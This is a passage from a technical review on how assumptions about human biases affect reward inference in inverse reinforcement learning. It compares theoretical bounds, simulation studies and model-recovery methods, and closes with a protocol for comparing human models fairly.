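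So the generating model in these studies is a person using a particular interface. An engineer who will collect preferences with a fixed question and instructions only needs to compare the models on that interface. A psychologist studying how people judge in general has to vary the wording, the training and the task, and check whether the same model still recovers the reward best. The existing experiments varied the interface mostly to push people towards a chosen model, so they show that the ranking can change but not how much it would vary among equally neutral interfaces.

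## Whether a model that predicts people better recovers a better reward

Outside an experiment, nobody knows a person's true reward, so researchers can't measure recovery error. They can still measure predictive accuracy by fitting each human model to some of the person's choices and checking how well it predicts the rest. If the model that predicted better always recovered the better reward, researchers could choose between human models by predictive accuracy alone.

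In case A of the delayed-reward example, predictive accuracy can't show which of two observers has inferred the right reward, because both fit the person's choices perfectly. One assumes that the person halves values at each step and correctly infers a reward of 2, while the other assumes no discounting and infers 0.5. Skalse and Abate point out that the error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to imitate the person, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know the person's goals.

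### Testing the models in new conditions

The two models no longer predict equally well when the delay is one step, because the halving model correctly predicts that the person waits 50% of the time and the model without discounting predicts 38%. It takes about 97 such choices, on average, to favour the halving model by odds of 20 to 1.

Other wrong models also pass this test. Suppose a third observer assumes that the person doesn't discount but dislikes each step of waiting as much as losing 0.5. If the later reward is worth 1.5, this model gives waiting a value of 1 at one step and 0.5 at two, as the halving model does. A fourth observer assumes the right kind of discounting but sets the discount factor at 0.55 instead of 0.5.

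| | Waits, one-step delay | Waits, two-step delay | Value of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 50.0% | 37.8% | 2 (true) |
| Model with a loss of 0.5 per step | 50.0% | 37.8% | 1.5 (inferred) |
| Model with a discount factor of 0.55 | 49.5% | 38.7% | 1.78 (inferred) |

The model that predicts perfectly has more than twice the recovery error of the one that doesn't. Adding a test with a three-step delay would show that this model is wrong, because the person would wait 32% of the time and the model predicts 27%. But each new condition rules out only the models that predict the person's behavior incorrectly there, and a researcher can't test every condition.

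### Small modelling errors and large reward errors

Hong and colleagues ask whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities of the model that generated the behavior and those of the assumed model. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. They decided against policy regret because in some environments a tiny difference between two rewards can cause large regret, so no bound on regret could hold in every environment.

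Their first theorem shows that an assumed model can be almost correct and still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is another model that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one and makes each observed action the likeliest in its state. If that other model is the one that generated the actions, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

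The proof constructs this person from the observed data, with a true reward far from the one the observer will infer. It changes how the person behaves under that true reward only. It places a tiny interval around each observed action and gives the actions inside it a very high probability density. The intervals are so small that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. But only the true reward gives the observed actions such a high density, so an observer would infer it if they knew about the intervals and miss it otherwise.

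In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The person's $\theta$ is almost 0, but they have a bias that applies only when $\theta$ is below 0.001 and makes the probability density of a narrow range of actions around 1 about a billion times higher. The observer sees one action, 1, and wrongly infers that $\theta$ is about 1.

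Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone behaves like this. They also note that the observed actions need not be typical of the person. If the person chooses actions in the sliver 0.1% of the time, a record of 1,000 choices would include about one of them, and the other 999 would point towards the true reward. The theorem therefore relies on an unlikely set of observations as well as unusual behaviour.

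### A limit on the reward error

Their second theorem needs two assumptions that exclude such cases. The first is identifiability: the true reward is the only one that maximises the likelihood of the data under the generating model. The second is strong log-concavity: as the reward parameters change, the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least a fixed amount $c$, for both models. Then

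$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the generating model, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one. The average on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the states that the person visits.

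With unlimited data, the inferred reward fits the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does under the assumed model. The improvement in fit can't exceed the divergence on the right, because no model fits the behaviour better than the one that generated it. The fit peaks at the inferred reward, and strong log-concavity means that moving away from this peak lowers the fit by at least $c/2$ times the distance squared. So the inferred reward can't be far from the true one unless the divergence is large. This version of the argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave.

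Log-concavity can fail, even though it matches the intuition that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The strong version also fails if behaviour stops responding to the reward. In case A, if $\theta$ must lie between 0.5 and 2, the assumed model's $c$ is 0.197 and the limit on the squared error is 2.78, close to the actual 2.25. If $\theta$ can be as high as 6, where the assumed model predicts waiting more than 99% of the time, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 82.

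The limit also depends on a divergence that researchers can't calculate without knowing the true reward. In case A, the model without discounting fits the observed choices perfectly when $\theta$ is set to 0.5, so its measured prediction error is zero. But the theorem uses the model's prediction at the true value, $\theta=2$, where the model predicts that the person waits 73% of the time. The person actually waits 38% of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.27. Knox and colleagues could measure prediction this way because they had taught participants the reward. An ordinary test on held-out choices uses a fitted reward, so it doesn't measure this divergence.

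Hong and colleagues conclude that if the assumptions hold, refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because reducing the limit on the error doesn't ensure that the error itself falls. Suppose the observer in case A, who ignores discounting, also thinks the person is five times as consistent as they are, with a rationality constant of 5. This second mistake raises the divergence at the true reward from 0.27 to 2.46, but it 
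moves the inferred reward from 0.5 to 0.9, closer to the truth.

Two further results limit the divergence itself. For a person with discount factor $\gamma^*$ and an observer who assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. A similar formula covers false beliefs about the dynamics. These formulas show that the divergence vanishes as the bias does, but they say little about its size. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the divergence could be as high as 500.

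### Simulated biases and ten players

Hong and colleagues tested the theory in grid worlds that roughly meet those conditions. The simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava, and 30% of moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. In all three grids, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred value of the goal was small too. In one grid the reward error rose especially fast as the person's beliefs became less accurate, but so did the divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

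The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game. These tests support the theory for cases with one unknown number and a narrow search range. In the grids, for example, the search covered values from 1 to 4, so the estimate for a goal worth 3 could not be off by more than 2.

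In the test with ten human players, the players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues treated the policy that imitates the players' pooled play as the true human. The assumed model acted like this policy with some probability and like a near-optimal player the rest of the time. As that probability rose, the divergence and the error in the pad's position both fell.

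The trouble is that the assumed model moves towards the very policy that generates the behaviour. When the weight reaches 100%, inference is matched, so the error has to vanish if the data identify the reward. The same thing happens in case A when an observer blends the model without discounting with the halving model:

| Weight on the halving model | Divergence at the true reward | Predicted waiting after fitting | Inferred $\theta$ |
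|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.273 | 38% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 38% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.003 | 38% | 1.52 |
| 100% | 0 | 38% | 2.00 |

The inferred reward improves at every step, but the fit to the observed choices is perfect throughout, so it can't reveal the improvement. In the test with people, Hong and colleagues saw no sudden jump in error along the path between the two ends. The test doesn't show what happens when a researcher improves a human model in the usual way, by adding a bias they have thought of. Such a change can improve predictions in some states and worsen them in others.

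Pooling the players can also make consistent biases look like noise. If five players consistently drift too far left and five too far right, the pooled policy drifts left or right at random. Noisy rationality describes that policy better than it describes any of the ten players.

An additional experiment kept the assumed model near-optimal and moved the policy generating the behavior from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. This is closer to normal practice, in which researchers assume noisy optimality and people depart from it. Divergence and reward error again rose together. The best evidence would come from comparing rival models of the same players, such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about gravity, to see whether the model that predicts each player better also gives a better estimate of the pad's location.

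### A more pessimistic theory

Skalse and Abate (2022) study the same question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and reach a much more pessimistic answer. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward that fits the behaviour exactly under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to a given misspecification if every reward the observer could find this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

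| Assumed model | When it guarantees the right optimal policies | When it guarantees the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only without misspecification | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person sometimes takes every action, and the likeliest actions are the best ones | If only the rationality constant is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | If the person acts like a maximum causal entropy agent whose reward has the same optimal policies | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

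The first guarantee for the Boltzmann-rational model covers any pattern of mistakes that leaves the best actions the most common. This explains the delayed-reward example, where waiting is best in both cases. In case B the person waits 62% of the time, so the guarantee applies and the observer correctly concludes that waiting is best. In case A the person waits only 38% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the observer gets the order wrong.

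None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, and left the matter for later work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, returned to it with a STARC distance, which ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. It runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one, and most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. (They rejected EPIC because it gives a large distance to some pairs of rewards that no behaviour can distinguish.)

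They found that with even the slightest error in the discount factor, these models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The reason is that potential shaping with one discount factor isn't neutral under another. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a direct route worth 1 or an indirect route that pays nothing on the first step and 2 on the second, which makes it worth 1.8. An observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and knows the value of the direct route. Both of these candidates fit the person's behaviour:

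| Inferred rewards for the indirect route | Value with a discount factor of 0.89 | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2.02 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 890, then −997.98 | 1.80 | −8.18 |

The first candidate is almost right. The second makes the indirect route look terrible to someone who plans with the correct discount factor. An observer with a discount factor of 0.8999 could cause a similar error by using larger and larger rewards that nearly cancel. Errors in the dynamics cause the same problem when reward moves between the possible outcomes of an action.

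Another theorem concerns any small change in the observed behaviour, whatever its cause. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a distance below 1 after such a change. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with a constant of 1 picks an option 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so a change of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred reward.

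### Sources of the disagreement

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they differ in how they measure error, which rewards they allow, and whether they require a guarantee for every reward or take an average over datasets with one true reward.

The choice of metric matters most when the rewards are close to zero. Inferring 0.01 instead of −0.01 gives a tiny squared error but the largest possible STARC distance. Skalse and Abate criticise squared distance because it can be tiny for opposite rewards and huge for rewards that rank all policies identically. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist and suggest using them in future work. But STARC distance can overstate small errors. If two options differ by only 0.01, an observer who confuses them loses almost no reward in the original units.

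Identifiability matters most for the discount factor. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best, and call ambiguity a separate question. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, and their theorem about discounting depends on many rewards fitting equally well. In the delayed-reward example, only $\theta$ is unknown, so the observer cannot infer rewards like 890 and −998. In case A, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 infers that $\theta$ is 1.92 instead of 2.

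The last difference is that Skalse and Abate's guarantees cover the worst case rather than the average, so a single bad pair of rewards can break one, however improbable the pair. They acknowledge this and suggest restricting the set of rewards, for example to simple ones. This works only if the true reward is in the set and the algorithm searches there. Setting a minimum size for rewards wouldn't be enough to make the result about small changes in behaviour hold, because a large reward can consist mostly of shaping, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Removing the shaping and then fixing the size would exclude the pairs that break this result.

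Hong and colleagues' assumptions are often closer to the truth in recovery studies where the reward has a few meaningful parameters. Skalse and Abate's warning is more relevant when the reward is a neural network that can assign any value to any step. The worst case then depends on whether the training method avoids extreme rewards, which can't be determined from either theory.

### Literal and pedagogic people

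The right human model also depends on whether people know that someone is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), by Milli and Dragan, distinguishes a literal person, who simply pursues their objective, from a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that will teach it to a robot. The pedagogic person assumes that the robot is literal, meaning that it interprets actions as if the person were simply pursuing the objective. A pedagogic robot instead assumes that the person is teaching.

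Suppose someone either wants only apples or likes apples and pears equally, and the observer initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. A person who wants only apples always picks an apple. A literal person who likes both picks each fruit half the time. A pedagogic person who likes both picks a pear 98% of the time, because picking an apple would suggest that they want only apples. The table gives the average posterior log loss after one pick. An observer who ignored the pick would score 0.69.

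| | Literal observer | Pedagogic observer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A pedagogic robot that sees a literal person pick an apple infers with near certainty that the person doesn't like pears, and is often wrong. Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch never does better than the reverse, in which a literal robot learns from a pedagogic person. They treat the problem as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, and compare each mismatch with the case where both are literal. Making only the robot pedagogic can't raise the payoff, because a literal robot already interprets a literal person correctly. If only the person becomes pedagogic, the payoff can't fall, because they choose their actions to suit the literal robot.

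The proof assumes that each person fits one of the two models exactly. Someone in between might pick a pear 85% of the time when they like both fruits. The pedagogic model predicts this person's choices better, but the literal model recovers their reward better.

| Average log loss | Literal model | Pedagogic model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the pick, reward known | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| Predicting the pick, reward unknown | 0.755 | 0.690 |
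| Recovering the reward | 0.285 | 0.305 |

Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. If $q$ is the probability under the assumed model, $p$ is the prior and $D$ is the behaviour, then

$$-\log q(\theta^*\mid D)=-\log p(\theta^*)+\big[-\log q(D\mid\theta^*)\big]-\big[-\log q(D)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss in predicting the behaviour when the reward is known, and the second is the loss when it isn't. So recovery depends on how much knowing the reward improves the model's predictions, which is 0.408 for the literal model and 0.388 for the pedagogic one. Researchers who don't know the true reward can measure only the second bracket, and lowering it without also lowering the first makes recovery worse.

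The gap in this example is small, but Shah and colleagues' best predictor of the optimal person's actions earned only 2.6% of the available reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training improved the partial-return model's fit but didn't make its inferred rewards reliable. In Knox and colleagues' study, though, the regret preference model predicted participants better and usually led to better driving. Better prediction often comes with better reward recovery, but doesn't guarantee it.

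### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two models predict equally well, researchers usually prefer the simpler one. In case A, that is the model without discounting, which has one fewer parameter but recovers the wrong reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to this practice in general. They assume that the observer sees only behaviour, knows neither the reward nor the human model, and chooses the pair with the shortest joint description. They conclude that the observer may well end up with a useless pair. For instance, the person in case A could value the immediate reward at −1 and the later one at −2, halve values with each step of delay, and choose worse options more often than better ones. This person would also wait 38% of the time. The observer would have little reason to reject this pair on grounds of simplicity, and none on grounds of predictive accuracy at any delay.

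Measuring simplicity in a different programming language might favour sensible pairs, but a researcher who chooses a language for that reason has already decided which pairs are sensible.

A more practical reply is to start with tasks where the person's reward is known. Shah and colleagues' first method learned the bias from such tasks, then used it to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. This removes the ambiguity between reward and bias, but only if the person has the same bias in both sets of tasks.

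The observer in case A could also assume that, when both rewards are immediate, people tend to pick what they value more and make no systematic mistakes. If the person could have the second reward without delay, they would pick it 73% of the time, and the observer would infer that it is worth 2. The halving model, the model with a loss per step and the model without discounting would all agree on this value. But these choices can't show whether the person's reluctance to wait is a mistake.

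When researchers teach participants a reward, they treat it as the true reward against which to judge each model's estimate. To apply the model that performs best to people's own goals, they have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing what they really want.

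## Telling a real difference between human models from an artifact of the test

A difference between two human models is real if one model keeps its advantage when the researcher changes the score, the environment, the sample of behaviour or the inference algorithm. Some useful results don't meet this standard. An engineer who will use the inferred reward in only one warehouse doesn't need to know which model does better elsewhere, but any claim based on that warehouse should be limited to it.

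### Two mistakes, ranked by different scores

In the delayed-reward example, let the immediate reward be 1 and the later reward, $\theta$, be 2. The person either doesn't discount or halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, and the observer assumes one or the other.

| Person | Observer assumes | Inferred $\theta$ | Error | Regret, immediate reward of 1 | Regret, immediate reward of 5 |
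|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not discount | No discounting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not discount | Halving | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Halves values | No discounting | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Halves values | Halving | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person who doesn't discount waits 73% of the time. An observer who assumes halving can explain this only if $\theta/4$ is 2, and so infers that $\theta$ is 8. In case A, the observer makes the opposite mistake and infers 0.5.

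Which mistake looks worse depends on the measure and on the choice being tested. When the delayed reward is really 2, an observer who wrongly assumes halving infers 8, and one who wrongly assumes no discounting infers 0.5. The first observer's parameter error is four times as large (6 against 1.5), but the two mistakes are equally bad on a ratio scale, since each estimate is off by a factor of four. In the original choice, the first observer loses nothing and the second loses 1. If the immediate reward rises to 5, the first observer waits for the reward of 2 and loses 3, while the second correctly takes the 5.

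In the table, the correct model never does worse than the wrong one, whichever score the researcher picks, but the table doesn't show which mistake is safer in general.

### Mistakes about the available options

An observer can also misjudge which options a person considered, and this error can look like a finding about the person's rationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. The shopper chose sensibly from what they saw. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

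Something similar can happen with delayed rewards. Suppose a person doesn't discount but overlooks the later option 48% of the time. They wait 73% of the time when they notice it, so they wait 38% of the time overall, the same as someone who halves a reward's value for each step of delay. An observer who assumes halving would infer the correct reward of 2, and in a recovery study this would look like evidence that the person is impatient. Shortening the delay to one step would reveal the mistake, because this person would still wait 38% of the time, while someone who halves values would wait 50% of the time.

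Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four 20 × 20 grids with lava and a goal in one corner. The reward had separate weights for lava, reaching the goal and each step taken. The robot was given the goal weight and had to infer the other two. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set. The robot then applied Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann model, once with the person's actual set of routes and once with a wrong set. The researchers generated 24 random pairs of sets for each of five kinds of mistake, six in each grid.

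Regret here is the true return the robot loses by planning with the belief based on the wrong set instead of the right one. A negative value means the robot got a higher true return with the wrong set.

| Could the person have shown the best route? | Routes the robot thinks the person had | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some others | −0.04 |
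| Yes | Some of the real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real ones and some others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the wrong set often left the robot's plan no worse. The mistake in the last row is the most harmful because the person's choice can be the worst route in the robot's set. In one example, the person had two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The other routes in the robot's set were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava, when the person wanted the opposite. This can't happen if the robot's set includes everything the person could have done and at least one of those options was worse than the person's choice.

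The average regret of 2.059 depends heavily on one run, whose regret of 24.7 is half the total for all 24 runs. The standard error is about 1.3. The experiment shows that this mistake can be disastrous, but it gives only a rough estimate of the average harm.

The results in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would pick the same route from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one. Swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain. A wrong assumption about the options can help because the robot was also wrong about how the person chooses. The simulated person always picked the best available route, while the robot allowed for random errors, so one mistake could offset the other.

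In another simulation, the person had a more realistic bias and considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best demonstration avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person instead showed a long route through lava. The robot's wrong belief about the person's options led to a regret of 0.666.

Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by showing people the options, as when they ask people to compare two segments. With demonstrations, they can repeat the inference with several plausible sets of options. Freedman and colleagues suggest choosing a large set when in doubt, which makes the most harmful case less likely.

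### Approximate inference

A human model can do worse in a comparison because the algorithm fits it badly. Many algorithms improve an estimate step by step and can stop at a value that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If this happens more often with one model than with another, the researcher may mistake the algorithm's failure for a flaw in the model.

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends starting the search from many random points, plotting the best fit against the number of starts, and adding starts until the fit stops improving. In small environments, exact calculation removes the need for this search, which is why Chan and colleagues used it in their random worlds.

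An approximation can also affect only one of the models being compared. Knox and colleagues tested a regret preference model, which needs the best possible return from each state, against a partial-return model, which needs only the rewards in the segment. They estimated the best return from a fixed collection of policies, which can only underestimate it, and any resulting error affects only the regret model. That model's lead is therefore unlikely to come from easier calculations, but if it had lost, the approximation might have been the reason.

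Parameter recovery is a useful check and is standard in computational cognitive science. The researcher simulates choices with known parameters, fits the same model to those choices and compares the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a simple learner choosing between two slot machines. They recovered the learner's rationality constant well between about 1 and 10, but less well outside that range. At very high values, further increases barely change behaviour.

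Researchers often summarise parameter recovery with a correlation. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues*, for instance, grades correlations below 0.5 as poor and those above 0.9 as excellent. But a correlation ignores constant factors. In the two-by-two test, an observer who wrongly assumes halving always infers exactly four times the true $\theta$, so the correlation is 1. Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the estimates against the true values, which would reveal this error.

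### Model recovery and the confusion matrix

Model recovery tests whether a study could identify the right human model. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits every model to every dataset and counts how often each one fits best. These counts form a table called a confusion matrix.

With only a two-step delay, this is hopeless for the halving model and the model without discounting, because both fit every possible frequency of waiting. Suppose instead that the person makes 100 choices with a one-step delay and 100 with a two-step delay, and that $\theta$ is 2. The approximate confusion matrix is:

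| Model that generated the choices | No discounting fits best | Halving fits best |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 98% | 2% |
| Halving | 19% | 81% |

Each row shows how often each model fits best when the researcher knows which model generated the choices. With real people, the researcher knows only which model fitted best and has to infer which one generated the choices. If the two models were equally likely at the start and halving fits best, the probability that halving generated the data is 81/(81 + 2), or 98%. A best fit for no discounting is weaker evidence, because the corresponding probability is 98/(98 + 19), or 84%.

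Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities an inversion matrix. They simulated data from five models of learning, ranging from random responding to a mixture of learning and habit. Their test always identified the simplest model when it had generated the data, but identified the most complex one only 30% of the time. The simplest model also fit best on some data from other models, so when it fit best, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54%. For the most complex model, that probability was 97%.

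These figures depend on the parameters used to simulate people. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less noisy, the models became much easier to distinguish, so they advise using parameters like those of the real participants. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated behaviour from 12 models with parameters estimated from participants and found that the two winning models, one optimistically biased and one rational, were rarely confused.

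Even a perfect confusion matrix covers only the models in it. The person who overlooks the later option waits 38% of the time at both delays. The model without discounting fits this rate perfectly but infers a $\theta$ of 0.5, when the true value is 2. A researcher who relied on the matrix would be 84% confident in a model that didn't generate the data.

Simulating the best-fitting model can reveal failures that its fit does not show. Wilson and Collins describe a task in which the better option changes partway through. A model that only repeats past choices predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than a model that responds to rewards. But when the repeating model was used to generate choices, it never switched to the new best option.

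### Testing a test on known people

Researchers can also use data simulated from a known model to check whether an experiment measures what it is meant to. To find out whether people rely on some piece of information, researchers sometimes remove it from a fitted model and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested this method on simulated people who repeatedly chose between four options with changing rewards.

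In one condition, the simulated people relied on rewards and had no separate tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice. Xie trained several neural networks to predict their choices, then swapped each person's record of rewards for someone else's but kept their record of choices. The average log loss per choice rose by 2.07 for the model that had generated the choices, but by only 0.08 for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A researcher who trusted the Transformer would conclude that these people hardly used rewards.

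A network can predict choices well without seeing the rewards because past choices carry information about the rewards. A language model trained on the choices alone had a log loss of 0.475, against 0.392 for one that also saw the rewards and 1.386 for guessing at random. The small drop in accuracy therefore reflects how the networks make predictions, not how people make choices. Before inferring anything from removing a bias from a human model, a researcher should likewise check that the procedure gives the right answer on simulated people who have that bias.

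### Unequal numbers of free parameters

A human model with more adjustable parameters usually fits the data better, even if the extra parameters describe nothing real. One remedy is to score the models on choices that they were not fitted to. Another is a penalty such as the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln T-2\ln \hat L$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $T$ is the number of choices and $\hat L$ is the model's maximum likelihood. Lower scores are better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter instead of $\ln T$.

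The choice of penalty can decide which model is selected. For the person who halves values and makes 100 choices at each delay, we can compare a model without discounting with one that fits the discount factor. With 200 choices in total, BIC's penalty for the extra parameter is 5.3. BIC would select the model with discounting in only about 29% of datasets, compared with about 63% for AIC, so a researcher who used BIC would usually conclude that this person doesn't discount. Running model recovery with the same penalty would reveal this risk.

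Leaving out a parameter can also distort the estimates of others. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a slight preference for the option on one side of the screen. A model without that preference estimated the learning rate and the rationality constant much less accurately than a model with it. A comparison of human models should therefore include nuisances such as a side preference as adjustable parameters in every model. Otherwise, a model that happens to absorb the nuisance will have an unfair advantage.

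### Which choices, and how many

The choice of items can favour one model. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model failed without pairs in which segments ended at different times. Both models must be given the same items, but the comparison still isn't fair if only one model can learn from them. Researchers can repeat the analysis, leaving out one type of item at a time, and report whether the ranking changes.

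Sample size also matters. In the confusion matrix above, 100 choices at each delay identify the person who halves values 81% of the time. This would fall to about 65% with 20 choices at each delay, not far above a coin toss, and rise to about 96% with 400. A study that finds no difference between two models may have had too little data.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate how much data they need. Piray (2025) proposed a general method for model comparisons and suggested that many published studies were too small. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection*, a response, examines the method's assumptions. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, another response, notes that recovery checks have become common but that there is little consensus on how to calculate statistical power. For a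 comparison of rewards, the simplest approach is to simulate the whole study, including the final score, at several sizes.

### Pooling people and counting them correctly

Fitting one model to a group can produce a reward that nobody in the group has. Suppose everyone values the later reward at 2, but half of them don't discount and the other half halve its value for each step of delay. With a two-step delay, the group waits 55% of the time. An observer who assumes no discounting infers a value of 1.22, and one who assumes halving infers 4.87, so no discounting looks like the better model. If 90% of the group discount by halving, the estimates become 0.65 and 2.59, and halving looks better. The ranking depends on the mix of people in the group. Fitting each person separately with the correct model would give 2 in both cases.

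Adding a one-step delay and fitting the discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because in the evenly mixed group a discount factor of 0.83 and a reward of 1.78 fit both frequencies perfectly. To avoid this, researchers can fit each person separately, or use a model that lets people differ but uses the whole group's data to help fit each person. Hong and colleagues pooled ten players into one policy, and Knox and colleagues pooled 50 people's preferences, so neither experiment shows whether one human model fits everyone.

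A related mistake is to treat every choice as independent evidence. Suppose ten people each make 50 comparisons. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of all 500 is only as precise as an average of this many independent answers:

$$\frac{500}{1+(50-1)\rho}$$

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces the 500 answers to the equivalent of about 85.

Simulations have the same problem, because running the same world thousands of times doesn't create new worlds. This weakens Chan and colleagues' main significance test, which used 20 random worlds. Their error bars are more conservative because they come from resampling whole worlds.

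Xie gives a good example of the alternative. Xie used separate groups of simulated people for training, for choosing when to stop training, and for the final test, calculated error bars by resampling whole people, and fixed the analysis before the final test. A study of real people can do all of this if it recruits enough of them.

### A protocol for comparing human models

The following steps combine these controls.

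1. **State the claim.** Name the human models, the people and the intended use of the reward. Choose the scores, test environments and rules for excluding participants before looking at the results.
2. **Simulate the study.** Run parameter recovery and model recovery with realistic parameters and the planned number of choices. If the models are hard to tell apart, change the task or collect more data.
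3. **Run the crossed test.** Let each model interpret behaviour from every other model. Add simulated people whom none of the models describes, such as someone who overlooks options.
4. **Teach more than one reward.** Assign participants to different rewards at random, so that a model can't succeed by having an error that happens to suit one of them. Show participants all their options.
5. **Treat the models equally.** Give them the same choices, the same candidate rewards, the same information about the environment and the same number of search attempts. Fix the scale of the reward in the same way for all of them.
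6. **Calculate the baselines.** Score an observer who ignores the behaviour and keeps the prior. Also score matched inference on simulated people, which shows how well an observer with the correct human model could do with this amount of data.
7. **Use several scores.** Report prediction of held-out choices, a measure of error in the reward and policy regret. Calculate regret in the original environment and in held-out environments where the expected errors would change a decision.
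8. **Resample whole people and whole environments.** Use the variation between them to judge whether a difference could be due to chance.
9. **Change one part at a time.** Repeat the analysis with another algorithm, another set of items and the excluded participants restored, and report every change in the ranking.

The prior-only baseline, which ignores the person's choices, is easy to overlook. Suppose an observer initially thinks the later reward is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 6. The average is 2.5, so an observer using only this prior waits, which is correct when the true value is 2. An observer who learns from the choices of someone who halves the value of later rewards, but assumes no discounting, takes the immediate reward and gets 1 less than by waiting. A study that compared human models only with one another would not show that the no-discounting model did worse than the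 prior alone.

If the scores still disagree after all this, averaging them would hide the reason. In the two-by-two test, the researcher would do better to report that a mistaken assumption of halving is harmful when the immediate reward is 5 but not when it is 1.

Four of the main studies used these controls to different extents:

| Control | Chan and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Knox and colleagues | Freedman and colleagues |
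|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched inference | Yes | Yes, when the bias is zero | In simulation | Correct options, but wrong noise |
| Crossed inference | Yes | Yes | With human preferences, which neither model fully describes | Yes, for the options |
| Baseline that ignores behaviour | Prior | None | Random policy | None |
| Inference | Exact in small worlds, approximate for driving | Exact state frequencies in grids, trained policies in Lunar Lander | Approximate for the regret model | Bayes' rule in small grids |
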